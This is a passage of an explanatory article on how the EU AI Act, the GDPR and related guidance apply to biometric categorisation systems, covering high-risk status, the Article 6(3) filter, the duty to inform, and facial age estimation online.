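The Commission also lists systems that point 1(b) does not cover, including border cameras that estimate travellers' age and gender, software that guesses customers' gender from their typing to personalise adverts, and age checks. These are not covered because Article 9(1) does not include age or gender.

Such a system can still be high-risk under another entry in Annex III. The border cameras could be high-risk if officials used age and gender to assess the risk a traveller poses. An employer's software that filtered job applicants by their apparent age would come under the entry on recruitment.

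Even a system that infers a listed trait can be high-risk instead of banned if it falls within the dataset exception. The Commission expects most systems exempted from the bans to be high-risk. A company that sells software for labelling photos by race, so that developers can check their data for bias, should therefore prepare for the high-risk rules.

Those rules require a provider to manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent staff to oversee it. Biometrics is also the only area of Annex III in which a provider may need an outside body to assess the system first. Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are official technical rules for meeting the Act's requirements.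 The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management.

### Can a provider avoid high-risk status?

Article 6(3) contains what the European Commission calls a filter. It lets a provider exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk, if the system does one of the following:

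- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares material for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions about people. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

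A system that profiles people can never use the filter. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. Software that infers a patient's health from their gait fits this definition almost exactly, so on the narrow reading of point 1(b), few biometric categorisation systems could use the filter.

The filter would matter more on the wide reading, because age and sex would count as protected traits. The Commission says in the draft that simply classifying people by age, sex or height "does not necessarily lead to profiling". Whether it does depends on the purpose. A shop that counts its visitors by age group draws no conclusion about any of them. An advertising screen that shows trainers to teenagers because teenagers tend to buy them relies on a conclusion about the person watching.

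Even the shop's legal position is uncertain. The Commission says that evaluating someone always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, and elsewhere in the draft it describes age estimation as relying on "a probability prediction". Its remark about simple classification fits a customer list with known birth dates better than a camera that estimates age.

### Who has to be told?

Article 50(3) requires deployers of a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it that it is operating. In its transparency guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) says this duty applies to every such system that the Act does not ban, including those that sort people by age or gender. The duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

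The law firm Addleshaw Goddard overlooks this point in its summary of the guidelines. It describes both biometric categorisation and emotion recognition systems as high-risk unless the Act bans them, but the Commission says this only about emotion recognition. A shop owner who relied on the summary might spend heavily on complying with high-risk rules when a sign at the door would be enough.

The notice must tell people that the system is operating, but the Act does not require it to explain why, so it can be very short. Deployers can use text, icons, speech or a combination, provided the information is clear, distinguishable and accessible to people with disabilities. They must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than the first exposure.

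The Commission gives the example of an exhibition room where cameras capture visitors' faces as they enter and assign them to an age group. A visible notice at each possible entrance would meet the duty to inform visitors, but a sign on the far wall would come too late. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, also uses age grouping as the example in its guidance, *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*. It tells deployers to adapt the notice to the place, the likely audience and the length of exposure.

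The duty also covers recordings that a deployer analyses later. The Commission does not explain how a shop could inform customers who have already left. A shop that might later run its security footage through age-estimation software would be wise to put up the notice before it films anyone.

Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The Commission interprets this exemption more generously than the similar ones in Article 50, which require a law that explicitly authorises use without notice. For this exemption, general rules on police powers that permit such use are enough. Because the Commission ties the exemption to the powers of law enforcement authorities, a supermarket that sorted customers by age to spot likely shoplifters probably could not rely on it.

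A deployer that breaks this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. As with fines under the ban, the higher figure is the limit except for smaller businesses, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026).

### What applies before December 2027?

The high-risk rules for Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the same day as the duty to inform in Article 50(3). The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change the date for the duty to inform. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the only grace period in that article is for marking AI-generated content.

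For sixteen months, a deployer of a high-risk biometric categorisation system must follow the bans and inform people, but the Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply. A clinic that uses the gait software must tell its patients about it. The Act does not yet require the clinic to assign someone to oversee the software, or the provider to document its risks, though medical device laws may impose similar duties.

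Under Article 111, the high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by a separate deadline.

### Does following the AI Act make a system lawful?

A system that meets all these rules can still be illegal. The European Commission says that informing people does not in itself make biometric categorisation lawful, and in its draft high-risk guidelines it says the same about high-risk status. Data protection law is the most important further limit. A camera that sorts people by their faces processes personal data, so its operator needs a legal ground under the GDPR and must not collect more data than necessary. The operator also has to explain the purpose, which Article 50(3) does not require, but one sign can give the information that both laws require.

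The GDPR is much stricter about the special categories of data in Article 9 than about other personal data. Pinsent Masons, reporting on the EDPB's guidelines for video devices, says that footage of a person is personal data but does not in itself count as biometric data under Article 9. Because the GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, a screen that estimates age without creating a template to recognise anyone usually falls outside Article 9.

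Health data are a special category under the GDPR whatever their source, so the operator of a screen that infers health would normally need explicit consent from each person. That is hardly possible with people walking past in the street. The AI Act permits such a screen as a high-risk system, but the GDPR would in practice prevent its use.

The police are subject to the Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. The directive allows them to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. A police force that used software to infer suspects' health from video would have to meet those conditions even though the AI Act does not ban the software and might not require notice.

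### Example: an advertising screen

Suppose a company installs a screen with a camera in a shopping street, and its software sorts passers-by to choose which adverts to show. The rules that apply depend on the trait the software uses to sort them.

| Trait | Banned? | High-risk from 2 December 2027? | Duty to inform? | What is disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf colour | No | No | No, because the system is outside the definition | Little: the Commission excludes clothes and accessories |
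| Eye colour | No | No | Yes | Little, unless the feature is ancillary and technically necessary |
| Age | No | No, on the Commission's draft reading | Yes | High-risk status: yes on the wide reading, unless the filter applies |
| Gender | No | No, on the Commission's draft reading | Yes | High-risk status, as for age |
| Health | No | Yes, on both readings | Yes | Little under the AI Act, but the GDPR is a major obstacle |
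| Religion | Yes, if inferred from the face or body | The ban applies instead | The ban applies instead | Little: a guess based only on a headscarf or cross is outside the definition |

The duty to inform extends even to categories that few people would call sensitive, such as eye colour. *Recital 16* lists eye colour as a possible category, along with hair colour and tattoos. The exclusion for ancillary features would not cover the company, for the same reason that it does not cover political advertising based on face analysis.

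The scarf screen falls outside the Act's rules on biometric categorisation, but the GDPR still applies if its camera films recognisable people. If a screen sorts people by several traits, the company has to check each trait. Software that sorts only by age would fall under the ban if it also began sorting by religion.

### Facial age estimation online

Some websites and apps check users' ages by asking for a selfie. Software compares the face with patterns typical of different age groups and predicts the user's age group. If the Act banned all biometric categorisation, these checks would be illegal.

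One reason for such checks is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 28(1) requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the article does not mention age verification, so it does not itself require platforms to analyse faces.

The AI Act does not ban facial age estimation, because age is not a listed trait. In its draft, the European Commission also says that age estimation is not high-risk under point 1(b) when it keeps minors away from harmful content or age-restricted services, such as online betting and loans. On the wide reading, it would become high-risk in December 2027. The filter would be unlikely to exempt it, because the software's estimate can decide whether a user gets in and so materially influences the outcome, even if it does not amount to profiling.

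The duty to inform already applies. Analysing faces to check age is not strictly necessary for technical reasons, because a betting site could check identity documents instead, even if it could argue that the age check is ancillary to its main service. The Commission's reasoning in the draft also supports this. The Commission puts age estimation outside the high-risk category because age is not a sensitive trait, not because the software falls outside the definition of biometric categorisation.

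A site that checks age from a selfie should tell users what it is doing, even though they will usually know. Article 50(3) has no exception for obvious cases, unlike the rule that requires chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with AI. One sentence above the camera button would probably be enough. The notice matters more when software estimates age from the way someone types, which the Commission also mentions, because the user would otherwise have no reason to suspect it. A site that hires another company to run the check remains the deployer if that company works under the site's responsibility and control.

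Data protection law is likely to cause more difficulty. RPC's *European Data Protection Board adopts statement on age assurance technologies* (2025) notes that age assurance technologies often process biometric data, possibly a child's. The EDPB's February 2025 statement sets out ten principles for age checks. According to Biometric Update's *EU Data Protection Board adopts age assurance statement with guiding principles*, the first is to respect people's fundamental rights, with the child's best interests as a primary consideration.

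In 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, objected to a similar use of the technology offline. It found that using cameras to estimate customers' ages for tobacco and alcohol sales was disproportionate and unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *Surveillance or safeguard*. The Commission's draft gives age checks at tobacco vending machines as an example of a system that is not high-risk. The two positions are compatible because the Commission was classifying systems under the AI Act, while the CNIL was applying data protection law. The CNIL's objection may be weaker online, where the user chooses to take the selfie and no shop assistant can ask for an identity card. A website would still have to show that a less intrusive check would not work.
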